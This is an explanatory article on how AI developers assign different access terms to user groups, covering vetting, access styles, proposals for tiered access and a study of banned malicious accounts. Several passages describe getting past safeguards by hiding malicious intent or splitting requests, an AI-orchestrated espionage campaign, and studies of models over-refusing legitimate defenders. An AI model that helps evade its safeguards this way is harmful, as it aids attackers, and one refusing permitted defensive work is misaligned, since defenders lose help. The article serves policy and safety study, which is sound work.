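# Risk Profiling of User Groups for Access to AI Models

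## Why the same model is given to different users on different terms

Companies that develop AI models increasingly offer the same model on different terms. A member of the public gets a chat window and firm refusals on dangerous subjects. A security firm that has passed some checks gets fewer refusals, and a government institute may get to test the model before its release. To set these terms, a developer sorts its users into user groups, whose members all get the same access. It gives each group a risk profile, which is an estimate of what the group needs, what it can do and what it is likely to intend.

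The practice is new. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey of unsolved research questions, still described a requirement that users prove, for example, a security qualification before using certain capabilities as hypothetical. As of 2026, OpenAI (maker of the GPT models) and Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) both run schemes of this kind for security work.

### One request, two purposes

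OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that the answer to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be used to repair the code or to attack it. The programmer who wrote the code and the intruder who stole it both start by wanting a list of places where the program accepts input that it ought to check. The word "my" doesn't show who is asking, since anyone can type it. This is a dual-use request, one whose answer can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose depending on who asks.

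Who gets access to a model matters more as the model becomes more capable. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown weaknesses in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a human directing each step.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models a more alarming request, which was to use a set of cloud credentials to search for files with names like "password", download them and clear the access logs. All three models refused when the request followed an openly malicious preamble and complied when it followed a different one. The requested actions were the same in both cases, so an attacker could get the models to comply by not admitting malicious intent.

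Linder and colleagues propose grading a request by its technical content and disregarding its stated purpose. Scanning code for common weaknesses does little of an attacker's work. Scanning it and then writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a weakness, does a good deal of it. If the model also searches the internet for victims and runs the exploit against them, it has done nearly all of the work. A developer can therefore use the text of a request to distinguish those that help an attacker least from those that help most, but not to tell apart the two people who ask only for a scan. An attacker can also get around the grading by breaking one forbidden request into several permitted ones, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge.

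A rule based only on the text of a request has to treat everyone who sends it alike. If 990 defenders and 10 attackers send the same plain scan request (the figures are invented), the rule either refuses all the defenders or helps all the attackers. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calls these errors over-refusals and under-refusals, and a real system commits some of both. The larger number of defenders does not by itself justify answering, because a small share of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm.

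*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help cyber defenders. It analysed 2,390 prompts, all with a legitimate purpose, from an American college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of all the prompts and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack, counting evasive answers as refusals. The three models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

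Stating their role did not help the students. Prompts with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. Students may have mentioned their role mainly when they were asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to remove the phrase, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be due to chance on a second attempt, but the result suggests that the phrase itself made refusal more likely.

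The reason for such suspicion is that attackers make the same claims. Anthropic acknowledges, in its published account of how Claude should behave, that Claude typically cannot verify who it is speaking with. Claude may still give weight to a plausible claim, as when a user who asks about maximum doses of a medicine says they are a doctor. But it can decline if its help would do enough harm were the claim false. Honest users can therefore be refused because other people lie, and nothing they type can change that.

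Safeguards can block people who are responding to an attack, as happened in July 2026 after an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose files anyone can download, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

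The intrusion came from two of OpenAI's own models. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to test their hacking ability. Vetting users would not have prevented the damage, because it came from models running on looser terms during a legitimate test, not from a malicious customer.

### What the access style changes

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers, which are automated filters that flag or block certain kinds of requests and answers. Developers also retain prompts and answers so that staff can later review an account and notice an attack split into harmless-looking pieces, though retention doesn't block anything immediately. Some organisations have an exemption, known as zero data retention, so staff can't review their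 accounts in this way.

Loosening one safeguard can leave another fully in force. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models responded to a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them on ordinary terms and to 2.0% once OpenAI had removed the outer filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built by training the same model further, responded to 95.0%. This suggests that the model's trained refusals, rather than the filters, blocked nearly all of these requests. OpenAI ran the test itself. The test covers only the most sensitive work, so removing the filters may well matter more for everyday defensive tasks.

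How a user reaches the model matters as much as which safeguards are on. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) uses the term "access style" for the way a developer makes some part of a model available. Access styles include chat; a programming interface, through which software sends requests automatically; fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the user's examples; use with reduced safeguards; and possession of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

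The danger of giving someone access to a model depends on uplift, which is how much more the person can do with the model than without it. Linder and colleagues describe a version of this as the gap between the user's present ability and the expertise that the model supplies. A textbook explanation of a common weakness may help a beginner get started but give an expert nothing new. Uplift also shrinks when the same help is available from a search engine or another model, so restricting a model reduces risk only to the extent that it offers more help than the free alternatives.

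An intruder of moderate skill who uses the model through chat, with safeguards on, can get explanations and perhaps some code, but has to carry out most of the attack by hand, and the developer can close the account. With reduced safeguards, the model may write and test the exploit. It still runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor the work and cut it off, though probably after some of the damage is done. With downloaded weights, the intruder can run the model privately, without the developer's classifiers and logs. Fine-tuning can remove the trained refusals, and nobody can recall the copy.

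Kembery and Reed therefore urge special caution about releasing weights. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, an earlier report by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy institute, also concluded that the risk of malicious use grows as access widens. The report drew on working groups, a survey and interviews, so its conclusion is an informed judgement rather than a measured rate. The same features also have legitimate uses. Hugging Face's responders could work because no provider controlled their access to the model, and the stolen credentials in their logs never left the company.

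### The groups and the three questions

Six user groups recur in developers' decisions:

- The public wants help with work, study and private matters, mostly through chat and finished products.
- Professionals in fields such as security and biology want full answers on the subjects where safeguards are strictest, because those subjects are their job.
- Researchers want to study how a model behaves and why, which can require fine-tuning or a look at the weights.
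- Auditors, who test models as outsiders, want enough access to find faults that the developer missed or would rather not publish.
- AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models, want to measure dangerous capabilities, preferably before release and with the safeguards off.
- Governments want models for administration, defence and intelligence, and increasingly want a say in who else gets them.

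A developer asks what each group needs, what it is able to do and what it is likely to intend. The group's needs set the upper limit on its access. For example, a team that repairs known weaknesses does not need a model that chains new exploits together, however trustworthy the team is.

Ability covers more than technical knowledge. Kembery and Reed list goals, resources, time and skill at drawing capabilities out of a model, and they expect that skill to change as better techniques spread online. Greater ability can increase both the benefit and the harm a user does with a model. A skilled penetration tester, hired by organisations to attack their own systems, can use a permissive model to help fix many security flaws, but one who turns criminal can do more damage with it than a novice could.

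Likely intention is the weakest part of the profile. Nearly everyone in a group may mean well, but the developer gives access to individuals, and one malicious user can cause most of the harm. Kembery and Reed expect modelling malicious actors to be a significant challenge, and they advise developers not to make firm statements when they have little evidence. These are serious objections to relying on the group's label alone, so developers add vetting, which means judging whether a particular user should have a given level of access.

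### Four things that vetting can establish

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides an access review into two parts. One checks whether the intended use fits the developer's policy, much as universities review plans for dual-use research. The other checks the user's identity and trustworthiness. In practice, reviewers need to establish four separate facts, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

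A user's identity is the easiest thing to document. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the US government's standard by Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, treats identity proofing as a process in which an applicant supplies evidence for someone else to check. A passport and a live selfie tie an account to a person but reveal nothing about that person's job or plans. Wybitul puts the cost at under two dollars a user and sees the main benefits as deterrence and a trail for investigators.

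Affiliation means the person belongs to a particular organisation. A work email address, a business registration or confirmation from the employer can support it. But a genuine employee may be acting without the employer's knowledge, and a registered company may do little actual business.

Authorisation is narrower than affiliation, though people often confuse the two. A penetration tester at a reputable firm may have permission to attack one client's website this week, but not anyone else's. A contract that names the systems and dates can document this permission, but an AI developer often receives only the applicant's assurance that it exists. That assurance is weaker evidence than the contract, and much weaker than asking the system's owner.

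No document proves what an applicant intends, and a signed statement of purpose shows only what the applicant was willing to sign. Developers have to infer intention from past conduct and from whether the requests match the work described. *Navigating Dual-Use*, from the security company Irregular, suggests provisional access with periodic human review of how the person uses the model. Such review gives better evidence than an application form, but it depends on data retention, and the first harmful request may come before the first review. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* combines photo identification, company registration, confirmation that tests have permission, and a description of the work backed by retained data.

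A criminal case shows how widely these facts can differ. In July 2026 an American court sentenced Angelo Martino to 70 months in prison. Martino had worked at a company that helps victims of ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. According to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, Martino sold clients' negotiating positions to the extortionists. In 2023 Martino also carried out ransomware attacks with two other security professionals, a colleague and someone from a rival firm.

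The press release mentions no AI model, and one case cannot show how common such people are. Still, all three had real names and relevant employers, so they would probably have passed a check of identity and affiliation. A check of authorisation might have stopped them if the developer had asked the owners of the target systems instead of taking the applicants' word.

The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of credentials as a bad sign. Someone who maintains widely used free software may have no employer to vouch for the work. Wybitul warns that requiring certificates that only some countries issue would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere, and proposes that developers review them manually until a better method exists.

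## Proposals for matching access to user groups

After vetting an applicant, a developer still has to decide what access to give them. At the end of September 2026, for example, Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and withheld it from the public for the time being, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). To make such a decision, a developer must judge what the model can do and who would use it well, and needs a rule that connects the two judgements. Researchers have proposed several such rules, but most have not been tried in full.

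Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes two ways a developer could prevent its language model from being used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, but then nobody would get a model that knows medicine. Or it could vet users and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis, which Shevlane calls a procedural use control. A novelist researching a hospital scene could then still use the model's medical knowledge, provided that the developer can find out what each user wants it for.

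### Committing to a procedure in advance

Kembery and Reed judged in 2024 that AI companies were making access decisions ad hoc, with little openness or evidence. One of their examples is Meta, whose chief executive had said the company would stop releasing weights if a model changed in a way that made release irresponsible. Meta had not explained how it would decide. Companies also have a commercial reason to err towards wider access, which can bring in paying customers even when it also helps malicious users.

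One proposal is a Responsible Access Policy, a published procedure for deciding who gets which access style. The developer tests the same model under each access style, because a model that refuses a request in chat may comply after fine-tuning. The developer also profiles each user group by its goals, resources, time and skill. The policy sets out in advance the conditions for granting or withdrawing access, how strong the evidence for each decision must be, and who is accountable for the result.

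Kembery and Reed suggest recording the decisions in an Access Assessment Matrix, with a row for each user group and a column for each access style. Each cell holds one of three verdicts: strong evidence that access would be safe and highly beneficial, a need for more research, or evidence that the risks might outweigh the benefits. Their own example matrix uses hypothetical values. The smaller table below is for an imaginary model that can write working exploits for many known software weaknesses. Its entries are illustrative and do not describe any developer's practice.

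| User group | Chat with safeguards on | Fine-tuning on the developer's computers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Grant | Withhold: training can remove refusals, and the developer knows little about the user | Withhold: nobody can recall a copy |
| Vetted academic researchers | Grant | More research: run a monitored trial | Withhold: few universities could protect the files from a capable thief |
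| A government AI safety institute | Grant | Grant: the institute needs to measure the model without its refusals | More research: depends on the institute's own security |

The cell for researchers and fine-tuning shows how the procedure works. In an invented example, the model writes a working exploit for 5 of 100 known weaknesses in chat, where it usually refuses, and for 60 after someone trains it on a few hundred examples. Academic researchers have the skill to produce that increase. They also have good reason to fine-tune, such as to study how further training weakens refusals, which they could not do through chat alone. The benefit and the danger are both substantial, so the developer needs more evidence. Kembery and Reed suggest that in unclear cases the developer let the group use the model for a sustained period through a secure, closely monitored interface. Before the trial began,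 the developer would write down what would end it, such as a participant training the model on attack code unrelated to the approved project.

A commitment to withdraw access does little once a user has the weights, so every entry in the last column is cautious. Even where withdrawal is possible, it can hurt people whose work depends on the access. Kembery and Reed acknowledge this, and they expect verdicts to go out of date as people find new uses for each access style. They also worry that companies might adopt such policies but carry them out poorly, which could weaken support for legislation without improving how access is governed.

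A larger gap is the lack of a method for turning a profile into a decision about access. Two careful developers could fill in the matrix cell for researchers differently from the same test results. The matrix would at least show outsiders which group the developers disagree about.

### Who counts as a trusted party

Kembery and Reed also criticised developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities companies look for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's framework at the time referred to restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trust. Kembery and Reed were encouraged that Anthropic had recently added references to access controls and a tiered access system.

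Companies have revised these documents several times since. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and includes capability thresholds among the shared elements. These thresholds sort models by what they can do but don't specify who should be allowed to use a model above the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise starts by identifying capability levels. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called its new governance section thin and noted that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Defining "trusted party" would be of limited help if the company alone decided who qualified.

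Access programmes for particular fields, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, now have concrete criteria. These two programmes cover security work, which is only part of what a full matrix matching access to user groups would have to include.

### Checking at the moment of the request

A developer that vets every user at sign-up burdens millions of people who will never ask for anything dangerous. Wybitul proposes to make the check only when a model is about to give a sensitive answer. The design has four steps:

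1. Experts divide a subject into categories of content and grade each by risk. For a dangerous pathogen, they might separate knowledge of how to obtain it, grow it, purify it and operate the special equipment. They would then judge how often each kind of knowledge serves harmless and harmful ends.
2. The developer attaches a check to each category. In the example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge needs no check, protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR need an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certification.
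3. While the model is answering, a classifier decides whether the answer falls into one of the categories, and the system looks up whether the user holds the matching credential.
4. If the user does not, the system refuses and names the missing check. When the classifier is unsure, the system can let the model write the answer but keep a fuller log and review the text before the user sees it.

A vaccine researcher may need to know which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so may someone who hopes to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it. Under this design, neither gets the answer without the certificate. The rule also makes it harder for attackers to get forbidden information by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, because those pieces require the certificate too. But Wybitul admits that some dangerous knowledge may break down entirely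 into pieces that honest people need.

The design depends on recognising sensitive answers reliably. Classifiers that read the model's output are available now, but they often have to be weaker than the model to avoid slowing it down, and attackers can exploit the difference. A developer could also train separate models and send each user to the one that matches their credentials. Knowledge missing from a model cannot leak from it, but Wybitul thinks maintaining dozens of versions would be impractical.

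Wybitul suggests storing each category's knowledge in a separate module inside the model. The model would activate its virology module to answer a virology question, and this would trigger the check. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge. The idea remains theoretical.

Wybitul argues that a developer can only gain by offering verification for requests that the model would otherwise refuse, because it gives honest users a way to get answers they were previously denied. Honest users do benefit, but each attacker who passes the check also gets an answer that the model used to withhold, so safety is unharmed only if almost no attacker can pass. Requiring credentials for answers that the model already gives to everyone would keep some attackers from getting help, but would inconvenience every honest user.

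To estimate that trouble, Wybitul imagined a badly calibrated system that required a check for everything related to pathogens. A keyword search of the topics in a million anonymised conversations with Claude suggested that the system would affect 0.85% of requests, compared with the roughly 0.5% that one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses. The overall rate understates the burden on the minority of users who would face the check, such as a virologist without the right certificate, who would face it in a large part of a day's work. The conversations also came only from free and Pro accounts, so the figure leaves out laboratories that use Claude through an API.

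### Choosing whom to help first

Wybitul's system acts only when users ask for something sensitive. Differential access is a more active strategy that aims to give people who defend computer systems a head start over attackers. A developer that follows it looks for the defenders who would do the most good with a model and offers it to them.

The developer starts by rating the model's hacking skills on a scale that runs from no ability to that of a well-resourced state, and goes by the highest score in any area. It then picks a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used free software, and lists the defenders who could achieve it. It rates each of them on maturity, meaning how secure the organisation is and how readily it can adopt new tools, and on criticality, meaning how much everyone else depends on it. With these ratings the developer chooses among three approaches:

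- Promote Access suits lower-risk abilities. The developer opens the model widely and encourages defenders to adopt it, perhaps with discounts or technical help.
- Manage Access suits abilities of medium risk and some of higher risk. The developer sorts users into trust tiers, levels of access that a user reaches by passing a defined set of checks.
- Deny by Default is for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the power of a state. Only a handful of defenders get in.

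An example of Manage Access has three tiers. Makers of major operating systems and large security vendors get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms, start-ups and independent security researchers get reduced safeguards. At this tier, the model will write an exploit to prove a weakness is real but will not plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary version.

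An organization can be critical without being mature. A water company, for example, may have one overworked technician and an account that an intruder could easily steal. Proponents of differential access would help such companies indirectly, by giving the model to their security vendors. With the most dangerous models, the developer could run simulated attacks itself and share the findings, so that the defender benefits without having access to the model.

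The strategy is much less definite about how to check who belongs in each tier. Its suggested minimum requirements include no history of malicious behaviour, no major regulatory violations and a record of resolving security incidents. These suit a company with a compliance department, but an independent researcher who finds flaws in free software has no compliance record to show, even though the strategy is meant to favour such researchers. Its proponents leave detailed criteria for know your customer (KYC) checks to future work. KYC, a practice taken from banking, means establishing who a customer is and what they do, both before and during service.

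They also admit that attackers may respond by hacking the chosen defenders, whose accounts have become more valuable. They add that a tiered scheme can widen the gap between rich and poor organisations, and that a developer that favours some security firms over their rivals may breach competition law.

### Pairing the user with a use

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Google DeepMind, proposes a two-part access review with a user policy and a use-case policy, because an organisation's good rating does not guarantee how its staff will use the model. Much of the review's detail comes from banking.

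Under the use-case policy, the developer decides which purposes justify access to a dual-use capability, after studying the threats and weighing the benefits. An applicant submits a statement of intended use, and the developer checks over time whether the applicant's requests match it. Warning signs include connections from sanctioned countries, a sudden rise in volume and a change of account owner. A user who wants fine-tuning may have to give the training data to the developer's staff, who would carry out and test the training.

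The policy also includes penalties for evasion. Banks in the United States must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers began splitting them to stay below the limit. An amendment then made the splitting itself a crime. An AI developer can similarly ban users for trying to bypass the model's safeguards or for lending their account to someone else, before any harm occurs.

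The user policy applies know-your-customer (KYC) checks to the person or organisation. The developer might ask for a government identity document, search news reports and lists of known terrorists, and review the user's past requests. Banks also find out who really owns a company when the customer is high-risk. Reviewing past requests favours established users, since newcomers have no record.

Each policy can catch risks that the other misses. Suppose a consultant with a clean record gets access to test one client's payment system, then starts asking about a hospital's network. The user policy would not flag this, but monitoring against the stated use could. A known fraudster who describes a sensible project would pass the use-case policy but fail the background check. Neither policy helps much against someone with a clean record who keeps to the stated project and misuses the results elsewhere.

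Developers can enforce these decisions in two ways. They can check permissions whenever a user tries to reach the dual-use capability, much as in Wybitul's design. This lets more people use the full model for everything else. Or they can remove the capability from the ordinary model and offer the complete one to vetted users through a separate connection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* does not choose between them and describes access control in AI as still emerging. It suggests releasing a weaker version first and learning from how people misuse it.

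These proposals leave most decisions with the developer. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would give them to regulating bodies such as national AI safety institutes. They sort AI systems into tiers. Systems for learning would be open to anyone, systems for research and development would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises, and the most capable systems would go only to vetted organisations, with full records of use. A system goes into the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its declared use and safety record. A developer could not get a powerful system into the open tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain concede that the science of evaluation is young and that some developers will publish their weights regardless. Someone would also have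 to decide which organisations count as vetted.

### Who defines "researcher"

Nearly all of these schemes give researchers more access than the public, so it matters who counts as a researcher. Kembery and Reed want developers to define terms such as "research organisation" precisely enough for outside watchdogs to notice when a company breaks its own rules, but they don't offer a definition. Sellers of synthetic DNA have had the same difficulty. American guidance, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes, recommends that they check that a customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community", so they have to work out what "legitimate" means.

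A developer could require a university post, but that would exclude independent researchers and admit academics who have no need for virology, such as historians. It could ask for publications, but a doctoral student may not have any yet. Wybitul proposes relying on existing credentials and names ORCID, a worldwide register of researchers, as one option for moderate-risk categories. Anyone can open an ORCID account, so the number alone shows little. A biosafety certificate shows much more, but not every country issues one.

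It seems better to base eligibility on the project than on the person. A developer that asks what applicants plan to do, and why it requires this access style, can approve a student whose project needs the access and turn down a historian whose project doesn't. The drawback is that someone competent has to read each proposal. Developers may also be poor judges of applicants who compete with them. Proponents of differential access suggest that an independent body could accredit experts instead, though that body would need its own definition of an expert.

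### Users who belong to two groups

Kembery and Reed's matrix has no rule for someone who fits more than one user group. For example, a lecturer who studies AI models may also run a small business testing the security of clients' networks. The matrix has a row for researchers and could have one for security professionals, and this lecturer would fit both.

If the developer applies the most generous row, the lecturer can use research access for unreviewed commercial work, and other applicants will learn to claim whichever label gives the most access. Applying the strictest row fails more completely, because every user is also a member of the public, so nobody would get more access than the public gets.

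The solution is to attach access to a role or a task. Wybitul's design already does this in part, because a biosafety certificate gives access to categories in biology and has no effect on requests for exploits. A statement of intended use ties access more closely to the task. The lecturer could file one statement for the research and another for the business, with a separate account for each, and the developer could compare each account's requests with the matching statement. This works only as long as the lecturer keeps the two jobs separate, and an answer the model gives for one job is just as useful in the other.

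Users may also stop belonging to the group that qualified them for access, as when a researcher leaves a university but keeps the login. Differential access schemes can require users to prove their eligibility again at intervals, so that those who no longer qualify keep access only until the next check.

### Whether a credential can stand in for intention

Wybitul argues that a developer needs to know who is asking and for what purpose, and that verification supplies facts that are hard to fake. No document proves intent, but people who mean harm may be less likely to hold a certificate or to risk using it under their own name. A credential is therefore more useful the rarer it is among malicious applicants compared with honest ones.

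Take 1,000 applicants, of whom 10 mean harm. That gives a base rate, the share of the whole group with the trait in question, of 1%. Suppose that 900 of the 990 honest applicants hold the required certificate, but only 1 of the 10 malicious ones does. The developer admits 901 people, of whom about 0.1% mean harm, and wrongly excludes 90. Now suppose that the malicious applicants come from inside the profession and 9 of the 10 hold the certificate. The developer admits 909 people, and the share who mean harm is still about 1%. The check has excluded the same 90 honest people and achieved almost nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

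The second case is plausible for security work, since security professionals have been convicted of ransomware attacks. Requiring a certificate may also leave the more dangerous attackers with access, because it first excludes people without training. Wybitul replies that developers can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. But stricter checks also exclude more honest people.

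Users' conduct is better evidence of their intentions, which is why Google DeepMind's use-case policy relies on continued monitoring. But monitoring lets the developer see the user's work. Security firms have clients' data to protect, and an intruder who obtained a full record of their requests could learn where those clients are vulnerable. Developers also compete for these customers, so a developer may win business by asking to see less.

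## What banned accounts show about who misuses models

When a developer bans an account, it has a record of what the user asked the model to do and can sometimes work out who the user was. These records provide a way to test an assumption behind many access schemes, that a user's skill, credentials and choice of how to access the model indicate how dangerous they would be.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Skill and access style did little to distinguish the more dangerous users from the less dangerous ones.

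### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through its automated safeguards and its own investigators. It banned other accounts during the year, but Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail about the user's methods. This favours people who worked with Claude at length over those who asked for one piece of malicious code and left.

Anthropic wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched the methods in it to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. The 832 accounts produced 13,873 matches, covering 482 different techniques. Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

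- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the user's intent was, how skilled the user seemed, what threat intelligence Anthropic had, and what the user did to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and tools.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how far the model could help with the requested harm and how risky the access style is. The programming interface and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, get the most points because they can automate an attack.
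- Impact (up to 30 points) covers the actual or possible consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues add them, so a case can still score highly when one part is missing or unclear. In an invented example, a user gets 30 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying gives zero, while adding gives 55. Anthropic wants to notice this user before there is a victim, and also to notice a beginner who means no harm but accidentally produces an exploit that spreads by itself while experimenting with a coding agent.

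The score measures how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It is also not a risk profile of a person, because up to 65 of the 100 points depend on the model's help and the consequences.

### Skill, access style and conduct

Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers in a network the attacker has already entered.

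To see whether skilled users were more dangerous, Guru and colleagues took the skill grade out of the score and compared it with what remained. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a person used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

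Anthropic attributes the weak correlation to the model now supplying much of the skill. That is plausible, but the way Anthropic chose the accounts could also weaken the correlation. Unskilled users who achieved little were probably less likely to be banned or to leave enough detail for the study. Leaving them out makes skill look less important than it is among everyone who tries. Claude's grades are presumably imprecise too, which would also make the correlation smaller.

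Users confined to chat, to the programming interface or to coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. This is a little odd, because the score gives more points for the last two. Unless those points are few, the chat users must have scored higher on something else. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, so there may also have been too few of the others to reveal a modest difference. All three groups used models on Anthropic's own computers and no one in the study had the weights, so the result doesn't contradict Kembery and Reed's special caution about weights.

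Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Anthropic's scoring method may explain part of this gap, because someone already inside a victim's network is likely to get more points for impact. Still, it makes sense that someone directing the model inside a live network is more dangerous than someone still writing code.

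A developer can't use this marker to vet applicants, since it appears only after they have access. It also doesn't prove malice, since penetration testers move through networks too. Guru and colleagues compared banned users only with one another, so their results can't show which features separate malicious users from honest ones.

### The rise in high scores

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

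The vulnerability part of the score also depends on what the model can do. Anthropic released more capable models during the year, so scores could have risen even if users had behaved the same way. The share of accounts above a cut-off can also jump after only a small change in the average score if many accounts are just below the cut-off.

The record of techniques gives some independent evidence. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Its use for developing attack tools fell by 12%, and its use for phishing, or tricking people into giving up access, fell by 8.6%. These changes fit a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but they are modest, and the typical account used 16 techniques in each half of the year. Risk probably did increase, but it may have increased by much less than the jump from 33%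 to 56% suggests.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

One case in the study received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic calls the attacker GTG-1002 and regards it as state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the operation from the choice of targets to the collection of their data.

The attackers connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools and let it run them. Claude Code mapped the targets' systems, exploited a weakness, collected login credentials and used them to move further into the network. People set the overall direction and controlled the final extraction of data, but the model made many of the smaller decisions about what to try next. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

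Guru and colleagues point out that the attackers used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. The campaign stood out for its scaffolding, the software that attackers build around a model so that the model can carry out one stage after another without waiting for instructions. An investigator who only counted techniques would have ranked these attackers with far less dangerous users.

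A developer could look for such scaffolding instead, but by September 2026 it had become common. Anthropic reported that the campaign's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can download free software that does much the same thing.

### Who the users were

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individual operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, whereas the statistics treat the 832 users as anonymous. Anthropic chose the operations it describes because they were notable or new, and says they "aren't typical misuse". They illustrate the variety of malicious users but can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

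Some of the attackers were the kinds one would expect. A Russian-speaking operator, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, especially in the Ukrainian government and among drone makers. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if they had, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

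Others had far fewer resources. A lone French-speaking activist used stolen access keys to target European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations. One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce false news stories for supporters of a political party. In the June study, Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, but one person can hold many accounts, as this case shows, so the study's 832 accounts may belong to considerably fewer than 832 people.

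Several users had backgrounds that might have helped them through vetting. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security at another. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations and broke into an education company and a retailer. A check of the students' identities and affiliations alone would have found a real university and relevant experience, but an effective location check would have excluded them because Anthropic doesn't offer its service in China.

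One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have earned bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. The bounties, of $2,000 and $5,000, came from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. A security researcher without an employer might show a developer a record of bounties as evidence of legitimate work. If the attacker's claim is true, that record would have counted in the attacker's favour.

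Real companies also misuse models. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French digital advertising agency, which had used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI characters, presented as real people, talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, so a reviewer reading a single conversation would not have seen the fraud.

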